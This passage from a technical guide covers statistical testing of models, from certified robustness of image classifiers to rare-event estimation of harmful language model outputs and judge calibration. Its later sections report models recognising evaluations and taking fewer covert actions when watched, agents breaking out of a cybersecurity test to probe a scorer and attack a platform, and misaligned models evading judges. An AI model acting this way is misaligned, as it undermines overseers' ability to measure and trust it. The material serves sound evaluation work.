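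The proof also assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, and they round more coarsely the further a number is from zero. Suppose a pixel is 0 in one image and 0.5 in another. Noise can bring both values close to zero, but in standard 32-bit arithmetic the values that started at 0.5 are all multiples of about 3 × 10⁻⁸, while the others usually aren't. A contrived classifier could use these last digits to label the two images differently, even though the certificate rules that out. An ordinary network is unlikely to learn this, but someone could build it in deliberately. Storing images and noise on one common grid of values removes this difference in rounding, but the proof must then be adapted to noise that is not exactly normal.

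### Bounding the failure probability by analysis

An operator who wants a guarantee for the original network can try to bound its failure probability mathematically. Weng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *PROVEN*, started from existing verification methods, which replace each non-linear step in a network with straight lines above and below it. Combining these lines gives a linear function that is never below the score:

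s(x) ≤ a·x + b, for every x within ε of the clean input on each coordinate.

The network can fail only where a·x + b is zero or more, so the probability of that event is an upper bound on the failure probability. Bounding the probability for a linear function is easy. If the noise on each coordinate is independent, symmetric and never larger than ε, Hoeffding's inequality gives

P ≤ exp( −m² / (2ε²‖a‖²) ),

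where m is how far the linear function lies below zero at the clean input.

For the earlier linear model, m is 10 and ‖a‖ is 5. If its 784 weights are equal, an attacker can cause a failure by changing every input by 0.071. With random noise of up to 0.47 on each input, the bound on the failure probability is 0.01%, because most of the random changes cancel.

The gains are smaller for real networks because the straight lines fit the non-linear steps less closely as the range of inputs widens. For a digit classifier with two layers of 1,024 units, allowing a failure probability of 0.01% raised the certified noise limit by 76%, from 0.032 to 0.056. On CIFAR-10, the gains were 11% and 16% for the two largest networks, which had up to about 10,000 units.

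For normal noise, Weng and colleagues give only approximate bounds, because the noise has no maximum and their linear function is valid only within ε. They rely on the rule that a normal variable stays within three standard deviations 99.7% of the time, but with independent noise on 784 pixels, all of the noise values stay within that range only 12% of the time.

Straight-line bounds can greatly underestimate how often a model is right, as a toy example shows. Let x be a standard normal input cut off at −3 and 3, and let s(x) = max(x, 0) − 1. The model fails when x is 1 or more, so it is right about 84% of the time. Between −3 and 3, the lowest straight line on or above max(x, 0) is (x + 3)/2, which gives s(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2. This bound is negative only when x is below −1, so it guarantees a correct answer only about 16% of the time.

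### Splitting the network or the inputs

*BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) reduces this loss by dividing the problem into cases. In the toy model, if x is negative, max(x, 0) is zero and the model is always right, which contributes 50%. Otherwise, max(x, 0) is x and the model is right when x is below 1, which contributes 34%. The total is the exact answer, 84%.

For a network, each split fixes whether one number entering a non-linear step is negative. The program recalculates the linear bounds for both cases, adds up the lower and upper bounds on their probabilities, and then splits the case with the widest gap between its bounds. It stops when the totals show whether the network meets the required probability. If the network's only non-linear step replaces negative numbers with zero, the program eventually reaches an answer, but k splits can produce 2ᵏ cases, so this may take too long.

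Wang and Tsiotras tested whether networks remain correct on at least 95% of noisy inputs, with a limit of two minutes per case. The table shows the share of cases each method decided, using the better of their two versions. The middle method, PV, splits the input ranges.

| Network | Inputs | PROVEN | PV | BaB-prob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 10% | 92% | 48% |
| MNIST, ten layers of 1,024 units | 784 | 7% | 7% | 57% |
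| CIFAR-10, ten layers of 1,024 units | 3,072 | 50% | 43% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, four convolutional layers | 3,072 | 3% | 0% | 33% |
| CIFAR-100 benchmark | 3,072 | 49% | 7% | 57% |

Splitting the inputs works best when there are few of them. With many inputs, splitting inside the network works better. The convolutional network in the table has only 32 channels per layer, yet BaB-prob could not handle it in two thirds of cases.

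These experiments give little reason to avoid sampling. Wang and Tsiotras estimated the probability of each case by Monte Carlo, with a confidence above 99.99% in nearly all cases, because calculating it exactly took too long with so many inputs. With plain sampling, 180 runs without a failure are enough to show, at 99.99% confidence, that a network is right at least 95% of the time. Those runs take a fraction of a second for networks this small. Wang and Tsiotras also used a sampling program's answers as the truth when they checked their method on toy networks.

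*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) splits the inputs into boxes, called hulls. For each box, a verifier tries to prove that the network is right everywhere or wrong everywhere. In the toy model, it could prove that the answer is right from −3 to 0.9 and wrong from 1.1 to 3. The inputs between 0.9 and 1.1, which have a probability of about 5%, remain undecided, so the model is right between 82% and 87% of the time. These bounds need no sampling, because under independent normal noise the probability of a box is the product of the probabilities of its range in each dimension.

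The program uses random samples to decide where to cut the boxes. It keeps mostly samples near the boundary between right and wrong answers and fits a regression tree to them. The tree sorts inputs into groups through a series of yes/no questions, and the final groups become the new boxes. Bad samples slow the search but can't make the bounds wrong.

On nine ACAS Xu networks, each with five inputs and six layers of 50 units, the method took 47 to 386 seconds and left 1.5% to 7.6% of the probability undecided. ProbStar, an earlier method that tracks sets of inputs through the network, left 4.6% to 12%, and a simpler way of splitting boxes reached the two-hour time limit on all nine. A rocket-landing controller with nine inputs was much harder, and the new method left 8% to 65% undecided, which was still better than ProbStar. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the number of boxes can still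 become unmanageable as inputs are added.

### When sampling is unnecessary

If a verifier proves that no input within the noise limits makes the model fail, the failure probability is zero, so sampling is unnecessary. It is also unnecessary if the noise is too small to change which numbers in the network are negative. The network is then linear over the whole range of the noise, so the calculation for a linear model applies. Both conditions are most likely to hold for small networks and weak noise.

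Analysis is most useful when failures must be extremely rare. The formula for the linear model gives a failure probability of 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ as easily as one of 2%, whereas plain sampling would need about 3 × 10¹⁵ runs without a failure to show that P is below 10⁻¹⁵. PROVEN's bound also becomes very small when the margin is large compared with the noise. But a method that leaves 1.5% of the probability undecided can't show that a model fails less than once in a million uses, however certain its bounds are.

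For a requirement such as 95% or 99%, sampling is usually the better choice even for a small network, unless the operator needs a mathematical proof. With 10,000 runs, the 95% confidence interval for a model that is right 99% of the time is about 0.4 percentage points wide, compared with at least 1.5 points for the boxes on ACAS Xu. Analysis is rarely feasible for large networks, so the operator can estimate the original network's failure probability by sampling, or use a smoothed classifier, which protects against attacks but needs more computation and is less accurate.

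## Testing language models by sampling prompts and responses

A trained image classifier normally gives the same answer each time it receives the same image, but a language model can respond to one prompt in many ways. It generates a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. Whether a user gets a harmful response therefore depends on both the prompt and the random draws.

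A setting called the temperature controls the randomness of the response. At temperature 1 the software draws tokens with the probabilities the model assigns. At temperature 0 it always takes the most probable token.

### A few bad prompts or a small risk on every prompt

Let P(x) be the probability that a response to prompt x is harmful. As with the road signs earlier, the average of P(x) doesn't show whether only a few prompts can produce harmful responses or all of them can. Suppose a tester draws 10,000 prompts at random and collects one response to each prompt from each of three models. She then collects 100 more responses to each prompt that produced a harmful one.

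| Model | Prompts at risk | Risk on each | Expected failures, first test | Expected failures, follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 1,000 | 100% | 10 | 1,000 |
| B | 1 in 10 | 1% | 10 | 10 |
| C | All | 0.1% | 10 | 1 |

The first test doesn't distinguish the three models, because the number of failures has the same distribution for all of them. The follow-up does, because the prompts that failed have a different average risk in each model. A prompt's chance of failing the first test equals its risk, so risky prompts are overrepresented among the failures, and the average risk of the failed prompts is E[P(X)²]/E[P(X)]. This is 100% for model A, 1% for B and 0.1% for C.

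The operator could fix model A by blocking the bad prompts, but that would not fix model C. Someone who sends any one prompt to model C 1,000 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful response, while 999 out of 1,000 prompts never produce one from model A, even when repeated.

Collecting 100 responses to each of only 100 prompts would probably miss all of model A's bad prompts. Neither design measures small risks on individual prompts well, and the first test would reveal only about ten of model B's 1,000 risky prompts. Rare-event methods can help with sampling both prompts and responses.

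### Rare prompts

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) appears to be the first systematic study of output probabilities over random prompts. Wu and Hilton set the temperature to 0, so that only the prompt was random, and estimated how often the model's next token would be a particular target token.

Wu and Hilton used three small transformers (the standard design for language models) with one, two and four layers, and eight distributions of prompts. Each distribution draws most tokens independently, for example by how common they are in English or in Python code, so a typical prompt is a jumble of words. For every model and distribution, they ran 4.3 billion random prompts and chose 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs. With that many runs, plain sampling would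 find a target with probability 10⁻⁵ about half the time, and one with probability 10⁻⁹ about once in 15,000 tests.

Two of the four methods use importance sampling. The simpler one changes the probability of each token separately. At position i, it draws token xᵢ with probability proportional to

pᵢ(xᵢ) exp(sᵢ(xᵢ)/T).

Here pᵢ is the token's original probability, and sᵢ is an estimate, computed from the model's gradient, of how much the token raises the model's rating of the target. The constant T controls how far the proposal moves from the original distribution. With T = 1, a token estimated to raise the rating by 2 becomes e² ≈ 7.4 times as common relative to a token with no estimated effect.

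This method can miss the effects of token combinations, such as when a target gets a high rating only if the last two tokens of the prompt are the same. The second method therefore uses the target's rating for the whole prompt and explores prompts with Metropolis-Hastings moves that change one token at a time.

The other two methods record numbers inside the model on ordinary prompts and extrapolate from them, rather than looking for prompts that produce the target. One fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target's rating and the highest rating, much as Levy and Katz did for image classifiers. The other takes the last list of internal numbers before the ratings and splits it into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines each prompt's first part with every prompt's second part, so n prompts give n² artificial samples. This is valid only if the two parts are independent, which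 a lack of correlation doesn't guarantee.

Both importance sampling methods did better than the recombination method, which did better than the normal distribution. The normal distribution was barely better than giving the same estimate for every target. Changing tokens separately worked best on the smaller models, while scoring the whole prompt worked best on the larger ones. Wu and Hilton think this is because combinations of tokens matter more in larger models.

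They remain interested in extrapolation because importance sampling fails when nobody can find a prompt that produces the target. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function that thoroughly scrambles its input. Finding an input that gives a particular 256-bit output is infeasible, but treating the output as random gives its probability as about 2⁻²⁵⁶.

The methods often returned an estimate of zero, which the scoring formula couldn't handle. If p is the true probability and p̂ the estimate, the formula is

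p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1,

which is infinite when p̂ is zero. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted every method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, which a tester wouldn't have in practice. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* replaces the formula with one that stays finite at zero.

The paper also shows that the ranking of methods depends on the penalty for underestimating. Under Wu and Hilton's formula, an estimate ten times too low scores 6.7 (lower is better), while one ten times too high scores only 1.4. The recombination method tends to overestimate, so it can beat the paper's own method, which applies multilevel splitting to the model's internal numbers, under this kind of penalty. When errors in both directions were penalized about equally, splitting did better on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied on the two-layer model.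 For a safety tester who prefers to err on the high side, adding a deliberate margin to an accurate estimate is safer than relying on a bias of unknown size.

All of this work concerns a single token. Wu and Hilton concede that an operator could easily filter out one unwanted token, and that the behaviour people worry about usually involves many tokens.

### Rare responses

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, held the prompt fixed and studied whole responses. They sent 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a safety benchmark, unmodified to five small open models with safety training. For each request they collected one response at temperature 0 and 10,000 at temperature 1. Another model judged which responses were harmful.

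| Model | Requests with a harmful response, one response each | Requests with at least one, 10,000 responses each |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, this is a rise from five requests to about 230. The number of responses per request can also change which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B when each request had few responses, but to more after 1,000.

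The last column counts requests that drew at least one harmful response in 10,000, so 74% is compatible with a very low failure probability on most of them. The count is also sensitive to the judge's errors, since one false alarm per 10,000 harmless responses would flag 63% of requests. The low figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests that this judge had a lower false-alarm rate.

This test took more than three million responses per model. To reduce the number, Angell and colleagues used importance sampling, basing the proposal on an altered copy of the model that is more likely to respond harmfully. The tester can calculate the weights exactly by multiplying token probabilities.

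Long responses cause the same problem as long traffic simulations. If each token multiplies the average squared weight by 1.05, a response of 200 tokens multiplies it by about 17,000. Angell and colleagues limited this growth by blending the original model's token probabilities into the copy's and letting the original take over after the copy had written the opening. Tokens that the original writes by itself leave the weight unchanged, so if the copy wrote only the first 20 tokens in this example, the average squared weight would grow by a factor of 2.7. They chose the strength of the alteration, the blend and the switching point with the cross-entropy method, using a tenth of the requests.

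With 1,000 responses per request, the estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 plain samples. Angell and colleagues estimate the overall saving at 10 to 20 times, and report that 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴. The method also worked for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (inventing facts), which they tested on two of the models with 20 leading questions each. The saving was larger for sycophancy, the rarer of the two.

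This comparison can't confirm the smallest estimates. A request with a risk of 10⁻⁴ produces an average of one harmful response in 10,000, so its reference value is very rough. Angell and colleagues also left out requests with a reference value of zero, so any request with a risk of 10⁻⁵ that stayed in the comparison had a reference value at least ten times too high. Some of their estimates, including one of 5 × 10⁻¹², are far below anything they could check by plain sampling.

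Such an estimate could be much too low if the altered copy rarely gives the kind of harmful response the original would give. This is the same error as missing a whole failure region in the running example. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls it under-coverage and warns that the estimate can collapse even when the proposal produces many failures.

### The effect of paraphrasing

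Users can word the same request in many ways. Angell and colleagues asked another language model for 25 paraphrases of each of the 313 requests and got them for 309. They then estimated the risk of each paraphrase. The paraphrases weren't meant to get around any safeguards, but they often changed the risk by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimated risk for Phi-4 was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst paraphrase.

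Like the best of several models, the highest of 25 noisy estimates needs a check with fresh samples. Angell and colleagues did this for 100 requests, drawing 100 plain responses to the original and to the paraphrase with the highest estimate. These are the shares of requests that produced at least one harmful response:

| Model | Original wording | Worst paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
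| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |

So wording does affect risk, but this doesn't show that paraphrases are generally riskier than the originals. If the original were just another wording drawn from the same population as the paraphrases, the riskiest of 25 paraphrases would still be riskier than the original about 96% of the time.

A benchmark with one wording per request measures only the risk of those particular wordings. To estimate the risk in actual use, the tester must also draw the wordings at random and use clustered standard errors.

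### Sampling from the original model alone

Angell and colleagues' method requires access to the model's internals, which outside testers usually don't have for commercial models. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, use a Markov chain, a sequence of samples each made from the one before, that needs only the model's responses. Let φ be a score that is high for the responses of interest, and b the strength of a bias towards them. The steps are:

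1. Start with any response to the prompt.
2. Cut it at a random point and let the model write a new ending.
3. Keep the new response with probability min{1, exp(b(φ_new − φ_old))}. Otherwise, go back to the old one.
4. Repeat many times, then increase b and continue.

This is the Metropolis-Hastings method again. The model's probabilities cancel out of step 3 because the model writes the new endings. With b = 1, the chain always keeps a response that scores higher than the last one, and has a 14% chance of keeping one that scores 2 points lower. Dorman and colleagues then combine the samples from all values of b and reweight them to recover the original distribution.

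They tried this on TinyStories-8M, a model with 8 million parameters that learned from simple children's stories. They gave it one fixed opening and asked how often it would continue with text that is very hard to read. Their score was a standard readability index,

4.71 × (characters per word) + 0.5 × (words per sentence) − 21.43,

on which 1 suits a child of five or six and 14 suits a university student.

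Plain sampling and the Markov chain each used about 400 million tokens. Plain sampling produced few or no texts at the extremes, while the chain gave estimates for texts that were orders of magnitude rarer. Doubling the length of the chains changed some of these estimates by almost their full value, so Dorman and colleagues claim only that the estimates are likely to have the right order of magnitude.

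Many of the rare sampled texts that were hardest to read were extremely repetitive, including one that repeated the syllable "ru" more than 50 times. The model assigned such texts a fairly high probability, although they were unlike anything in its training data.

For a commercial model, the tester would need an interface that can continue a response from the middle. Like splitting, the chain also needs a score that rises gradually as responses approach the behaviour of interest. A yes-or-no judge doesn't provide such a score.

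*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) also samples only from the original model, but splits promising responses while the model is still writing them, much as Kahn and Harris split neutrons. Suppose the model has started 1,000 responses, each with a weight of 0.001, and ten of them look as if they might become harmful. The tester could replace those ten with 500 copies in total, each with a weight of 0.01/500 = 0.00002, and keep 500 of the other 990, each with a weight of 0.99/500 = 0.00198, so that the weights still add up to 1.

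The model then continues all 1,000 responses. If 2% of the promising copies become harmful and none of the others do, the estimate is 10 × 0.00002 = 0.0002. Plain sampling with 1,000 responses would have an 18% chance of finding at least one failure.

Liu and colleagues use the model's internal numbers to judge which responses are promising, so their method also needs access to those numbers, but it doesn't need an altered copy of the model. They prove that the estimate is correct on average even if the tester chooses the groups badly, but a bad choice makes it noisy. In the example, a single harmful response from the unpromising group would add 0.002 to the estimate, which is ten times the true probability.

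Another advantage is that the samples remain valid if the tester later changes the definition of harm, whereas an altered copy chosen for one kind of harm may miss another.

### Forecasting the worst prompt in a deployment

After measuring the risk of each prompt in a test set, an operator will want to know how bad the worst prompt in actual use will be. If F(τ) is the share of prompts with a risk of at most τ, the probability that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is

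1 − F(τ)ⁿ.

If 1% of prompts have a risk above 10%, for example, then 100 new prompts have a 63% chance of including one.

Angell and colleagues estimated F from a random 30% of their 7,725 paraphrases and used it to predict the worst risks in the remaining 70%. The predictions were close, but the test was easy because a random split puts paraphrases of the same request in both parts. The method also can't predict a risk higher than the highest one in the sample used to estimate F, since F is already 1 at that value.

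Going beyond the test set requires extrapolation. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in big samples, offers a way to do it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, apply it as follows:

1. Estimate the risk P(x) of each of m test prompts and convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln P(x)), which rises with the risk.
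2. Take the ten highest scores. For each one, calculate the share of test prompts that score at least that much, which is 1/m for the highest and 10/m for the tenth.
3. Fit a straight line to the logarithms of these shares, ln(share) = aψ + c.
4. Find the score at which the line gives a share of 1/n, and convert it back to a risk. This is the forecast for the worst of n prompts.

The straight line means that ln P shrinks in size by the same factor with every tenfold increase in the number of prompts. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 typically has a risk of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has a risk of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. If it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase, the forecast risk is 0.002 for the worst prompt in 10,000 and 0.017 for the worst in 100,000.

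Under the theory, the largest values from many distributions follow one of three forms as the sample grows. The straight line applies to one of them, the Gumbel distribution. Jones and colleagues assume this form and justify it mainly by the accuracy of the forecasts.

The researchers tested the forecasts on two Claude models from 2024 and on versions of those models without safety training. For each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical or biological substances, they generated 100,000 prompts. To save computation, they calculated the probability of one particular harmful answer rather than of any harmful answer. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

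The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time for forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores.

Some forecasts, however, were far off. The average error across all the tests was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. The 72% of forecasts within a factor of ten contributed at most 0.72 to that average, so the remaining 28% must have been wrong by more than three orders of magnitude on average. An operator should therefore treat a single forecast as a rough warning, especially since it depends on only ten prompts.

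The probability of one fixed answer also excludes responses that give the same information in other words. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 responses per prompt and counted those that contained a key term. In 75% of cases, the method then correctly predicted whether the worst prompt's risk would exceed 50%. Angell and colleagues suggest that their estimates, which need less computation, could replace the fixed answer, and combining the two methods seems sensible.

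Small risks can add up across many prompts. If 100,000 prompts each have a risk of 10⁻⁵, the chance of at least one harmful response is 63%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined risk, by drawing risks at random from the test set and the fitted line. With 1,000 test prompts, their average error was 1.3 orders of magnitude.

All these forecasts assume that future prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Jones and colleagues didn't test what happens when this assumption fails, as it does when users change their prompts in response to the model's refusals. A rare kind of prompt may also be missing from the test set, and then it can't affect the line.

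### Conversations and agents

Angell and colleagues tested only single exchanges, with models that don't write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, but they outline how to extend the method. For a reasoning model, the weight would cover the reasoning as well as the answer. For a conversation, a simulated user would reply to each response, and the method would multiply the weights from all the turns. The simulated user's probabilities cancel because it behaves the same way towards the original model and the altered copy.

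In long conversations, the weights would vary enormously unless the tester used the altered copy in only one or two turns, and she would have to know which turns matter.

Agents use a language model to carry out tasks that can take hundreds of steps. If each step has an independent 10⁻⁵ chance of a serious mistake, a 200-step task has about a 0.2% chance of at least one. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* cites agents as a reason to study rare failures, and points out that if a billion people ran them continuously, a failure that occurs once in a billion runs could happen many times.

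For long tasks, splitting looks more promising than importance sampling, as it does for simulated traffic. Splitting requires an environment that the tester can copy and restart, such as a simulated computer, so it doesn't work on live websites or with real people. Without such an environment, the tester has to run every task from start to finish. Showing with 95% confidence that an agent fails in at most 0.1% of tasks takes about 3,000 runs without a failure, or 500 hours if each task takes ten minutes.

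## Checking and reporting the result

A confidence interval accounts only for random variation in sampling, not for mistakes in the sampling program, wrong failure labels or test inputs that don't resemble real use. Any of these can make the estimate wrong by a factor of ten or more, so the tester has to check for each one separately.

### Running the program on a known answer

The easiest check is to run the sampling code on a problem whose exact answer is known. In the running example at t = 3, a correct program finds between 7 and 21 failures in 10,000 runs about 96% of the time. A count of 40 almost certainly indicates a mistake.

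One common error is to give a random-number function the variance when it expects the standard deviation. The running example doesn't reveal this error because both are 1. If the inputs have a standard deviation of 2, the exact failure probability at t = 3 is 1 − Φ(1.5), or 6.7%, but a program that uses the variance of 4 as the standard deviation gives 23%.

A tester who uses importance sampling or splitting should also try t = 4.5, and then add the second failure region at z ≤ −4 to see whether the method finds it. She can check the code that runs the model and records the results by replacing the model with a stand-in that fails on a known share of inputs.

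The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) works through similar examples in *Supplement 1 to the GUM* (2008), which covers Monte Carlo methods for the international guide to measurement uncertainty. One example adds four independent standard normal quantities, so 95% of the sums lie between −3.92 and 3.92. A run with 100,000 draws estimated these limits as −3.94 and 3.92, and two runs with a million draws each matched the exact limits to two decimal places.

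### Repeating the test with new seeds

In another of JCGM's examples, the four quantities are uniform and the exact limits are ±3.88. JCGM checked whether a simpler normal approximation, which gives ±3.92, agreed with the Monte Carlo limits to within 0.05. It did in one run of about a million draws, but not in another of 860,000. The true difference is 0.04, which is close enough to 0.05 for random error to change the result. Someone who did only one run wouldn't have known how close the decision was.

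The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Guiding Principles for Monte Carlo Analysis* (1997) advises analysts to repeat a simulation with several non-overlapping parts of the random sequence and to record every seed. The results should vary about as much as the standard error predicts. Much larger variation may mean that the runs are not independent or that a few importance weights dominate the estimate.

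Too little variation is also a warning sign. Suppose eight processors each do 10,000 runs, but the program gives all of them the same seed. The 80,000 results are then the same 10,000 results repeated eight times, so the calculated standard error is too small by a factor of 2.8.

### Comparing two models on the same inputs

Testing two models on the same inputs measures the difference between them more precisely, as explained earlier. Suppose model A fails on 2% of inputs, model B fails on 1.5%, and both fail on the same 1.2%. Then only A fails on 0.8% of inputs, and only B fails on 0.3%. Score an input as 1 if only A fails, −1 if only B fails, and 0 otherwise. The average score is the difference between the failure rates, 0.5 percentage points, and the variance of one score is

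0.008 + 0.003 − 0.005² ≈ 0.011.

With 10,000 shared inputs, the standard error of the difference is 0.10 points. If each model had its own 10,000 inputs, the two variances would add up to 0.02 × 0.98 + 0.015 × 0.985 ≈ 0.034, and the standard error would be 0.19 points. The tester would need about 31,000 separate inputs per model to match the paired test's standard error.

Only the inputs on which exactly one model fails affect the comparison, and there may be few of them. Out of 1,000 inputs, there might be eight on which only model A fails and three on which only model B fails. If the models were equally good, each of these 11 inputs would be equally likely to favor either model, and a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur 23% of the time.

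Pairing helps only if the models tend to fail on the same inputs. If every prompt has the same small risk of failure, as it did for language model C in the earlier example, two models' failures coincide only by chance and pairing gains nothing.

### Checking the failure label

When the tested system is a language model, another model often judges which responses are harmful. Suppose the judge flags 90% of harmful responses and wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000. If the true failure probability is 10⁻⁴, the share of responses flagged is

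R = 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.001 × 0.9999 ≈ 0.00109.

This is about 11 times the true rate, and only one flagged response in 12 is really harmful.

Counting the prompts with at least one flagged response makes the problem worse. If a judge wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless responses, it will flag 63% of prompts sampled 10,000 times each. The lowest share of requests that Angell and colleagues reported as flagged was 17.9%, for Olmo-3-7B. If false alarms were spread evenly over the requests, their judge raised at most about one per 50,000 responses from that model. That is very good for a judge, but the false-alarm rate could still be 20 times a true risk of one in a million.

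The result also depends on the cut-off for counting a response as harmful. The judge gave each response one of five scores from 0 to 1, and Angell and colleagues counted 0.75 or more as harmful. A higher cut-off would reduce false alarms but miss more harmful responses, so results for more than one cut-off are worth reporting.

If the judge flags a share a of harmful responses and a share b of harmless ones, then R = aP + b(1 − P), and the tester can correct the reported rate with

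P = (R − b)/(a − b).

People label a sample of responses so that the tester can estimate a and b. The correction works well when failures are common. If the judge flags 20% of responses, with a = 0.9 and b = 0.05, the corrected rate is 17.6%, and raising b to 0.06 lowers the corrected rate by only about one percentage point.

At low rates, the formula subtracts two nearly equal numbers, such as 0.00109 and 0.001 in the first example. If people label 10,000 harmless responses to estimate b, the judge will have wrongly flagged about ten of them, give or take three. That uncertainty alone gives the corrected failure probability a standard error of 0.00035, more than three times the true probability. The corrected estimate would be negative about 40% of the time. Reducing the relative error to 10% would take about 12 million labelled harmless responses.

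Having people read every response the judge flags is much more efficient. Out of a million responses, they would read about 1,090 and find about 90 harmful ones. Dividing 90 by 0.9 to allow for the harmful responses the judge missed gives an estimate of 100 in a million, with a relative error of roughly 10%. The judge's false alarms take time to read but don't bias the estimate, provided the readers recognise them.

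Missed failures are harder to deal with. About ten of the 999,000 responses the judge passed would be harmful, and a random sample of 10,000 from that group would have only a 10% chance of containing one. The tester therefore has to estimate *a* from harmful responses collected elsewhere, which may be easier to recognise. Angell and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could produce harmful responses that evade the judge altogether.

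The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, advises outside evaluators to validate automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample (*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, 2026). This works well for common failures. But if one response in 10,000 is harmful, a representative sample of 1,000 has a 90% chance of containing none, so it can't show how many harmful responses the automated scorer misses. Human reviewers also need to label the responses that the scorer flags.

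NAAIMES also tells evaluators to use the same graders and scoring rules for every model in a comparison. If the judge's error rates are the same for both models, the false alarms cancel and the reported difference is a − b times the true one. But if the judge is more likely to flag one model's outputs because of their style, pairing only makes a false difference look more certain.

### Checking that the inputs still represent use

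Real inputs change after the test. Suppose fog rises from 1% to 1.5% of the pedestrian detector's scenes and clear weather falls to match. By the earlier figures, the failure probability rises from 0.00068 to 0.00093. In 10,000 scenes, the expected number of failures would rise only from about seven to nine, too small a change to notice. But the expected number of foggy scenes would rise from 100 to 150, five standard deviations above the number expected under the original profile. Monitoring the inputs can therefore reveal drift long before the failures do, if the operator monitors the right feature. For example, counting foggy scenes wouldn't reveal that the fog had become thicker.

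The operator can recalculate the failure probability from the new shares, but a new situation, such as snow, requires new tests. NIST's ARIA pilot assesses language models across varied real-world conditions. It combines expert annotation with feedback from human testers, according to GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*.

The tester can also make the inputs less representative by changing the test after seeing the results. Suppose a model fails on 50 of 1,000 scenes. The tester reviews only those 50, decides that ten are unrealistic and removes them, which lowers the failure rate from 5% to about 4%. But if a fifth of the passing scenes are equally unrealistic, removing those too leaves 40 failures in 800 scenes, which is 5% again.

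Choosing among several tests has a similar effect. If a tester tries 20 kinds of noise that make no difference, and each comparison has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear to matter. (Stopping as soon as the result looks good requires a sequential method, as explained earlier.)

A tester sometimes needs to change the test because a first batch of responses reveals that the scoring rules are ambiguous or that the model has misunderstood the task. NAAIMES tells evaluators to document each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. The tester should then run the final version of the test on fresh inputs and report that result.

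### Models that recognise a test

A language model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. If a model fails once in 1,000 uses, but recognises 90% of test prompts and never fails on those, the test will give a failure probability of about 0.0001. With a million runs, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.00008 to 0.00012, far below the true 0.001. A hundred million runs would narrow the interval around the same wrong value, because every run measures the model's behaviour in the test.

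There is evidence that models can recognise tests and that they behave differently when they do. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 data sets and asked whether each came from a test. Given a randomly chosen test and a randomly chosen real interaction, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) reports causal evidence that models take fewer covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, when they are aware of being evaluated.

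In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation organisation METR concluded in August 2026 that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked. This suggests they knew something was scoring them, but it doesn't show how they would have behaved outside a test.

PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a programme that NIST launched after that incident to test models on blind data. Keeping the data secret prevents a model from memorising the answers, but the model can still recognise an unfamiliar question as a test. A better check is to mix test prompts with prompts from real use, or to give the model the same task with and without signs of a test. If the failure rates differ, the test result doesn't apply to real use, but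 even if they agree, the model may still have recognised both versions as tests.

### What to report

A reader needs enough detail to repeat the test and to disagree with its assumptions. A report on the pedestrian detector might include these entries, with invented results:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Version 4.2, with all settings, unchanged during the test |
| Failure | Model gives a pedestrian a probability of 10% or less; two people checked the scene labels |
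| Inputs | 100,000 independently chosen scenes from six months of use: 90% clear, 9% rain, 1% fog |
| Reason for this choice | The cameras will stay in the same city; the shares come from the operator's log |
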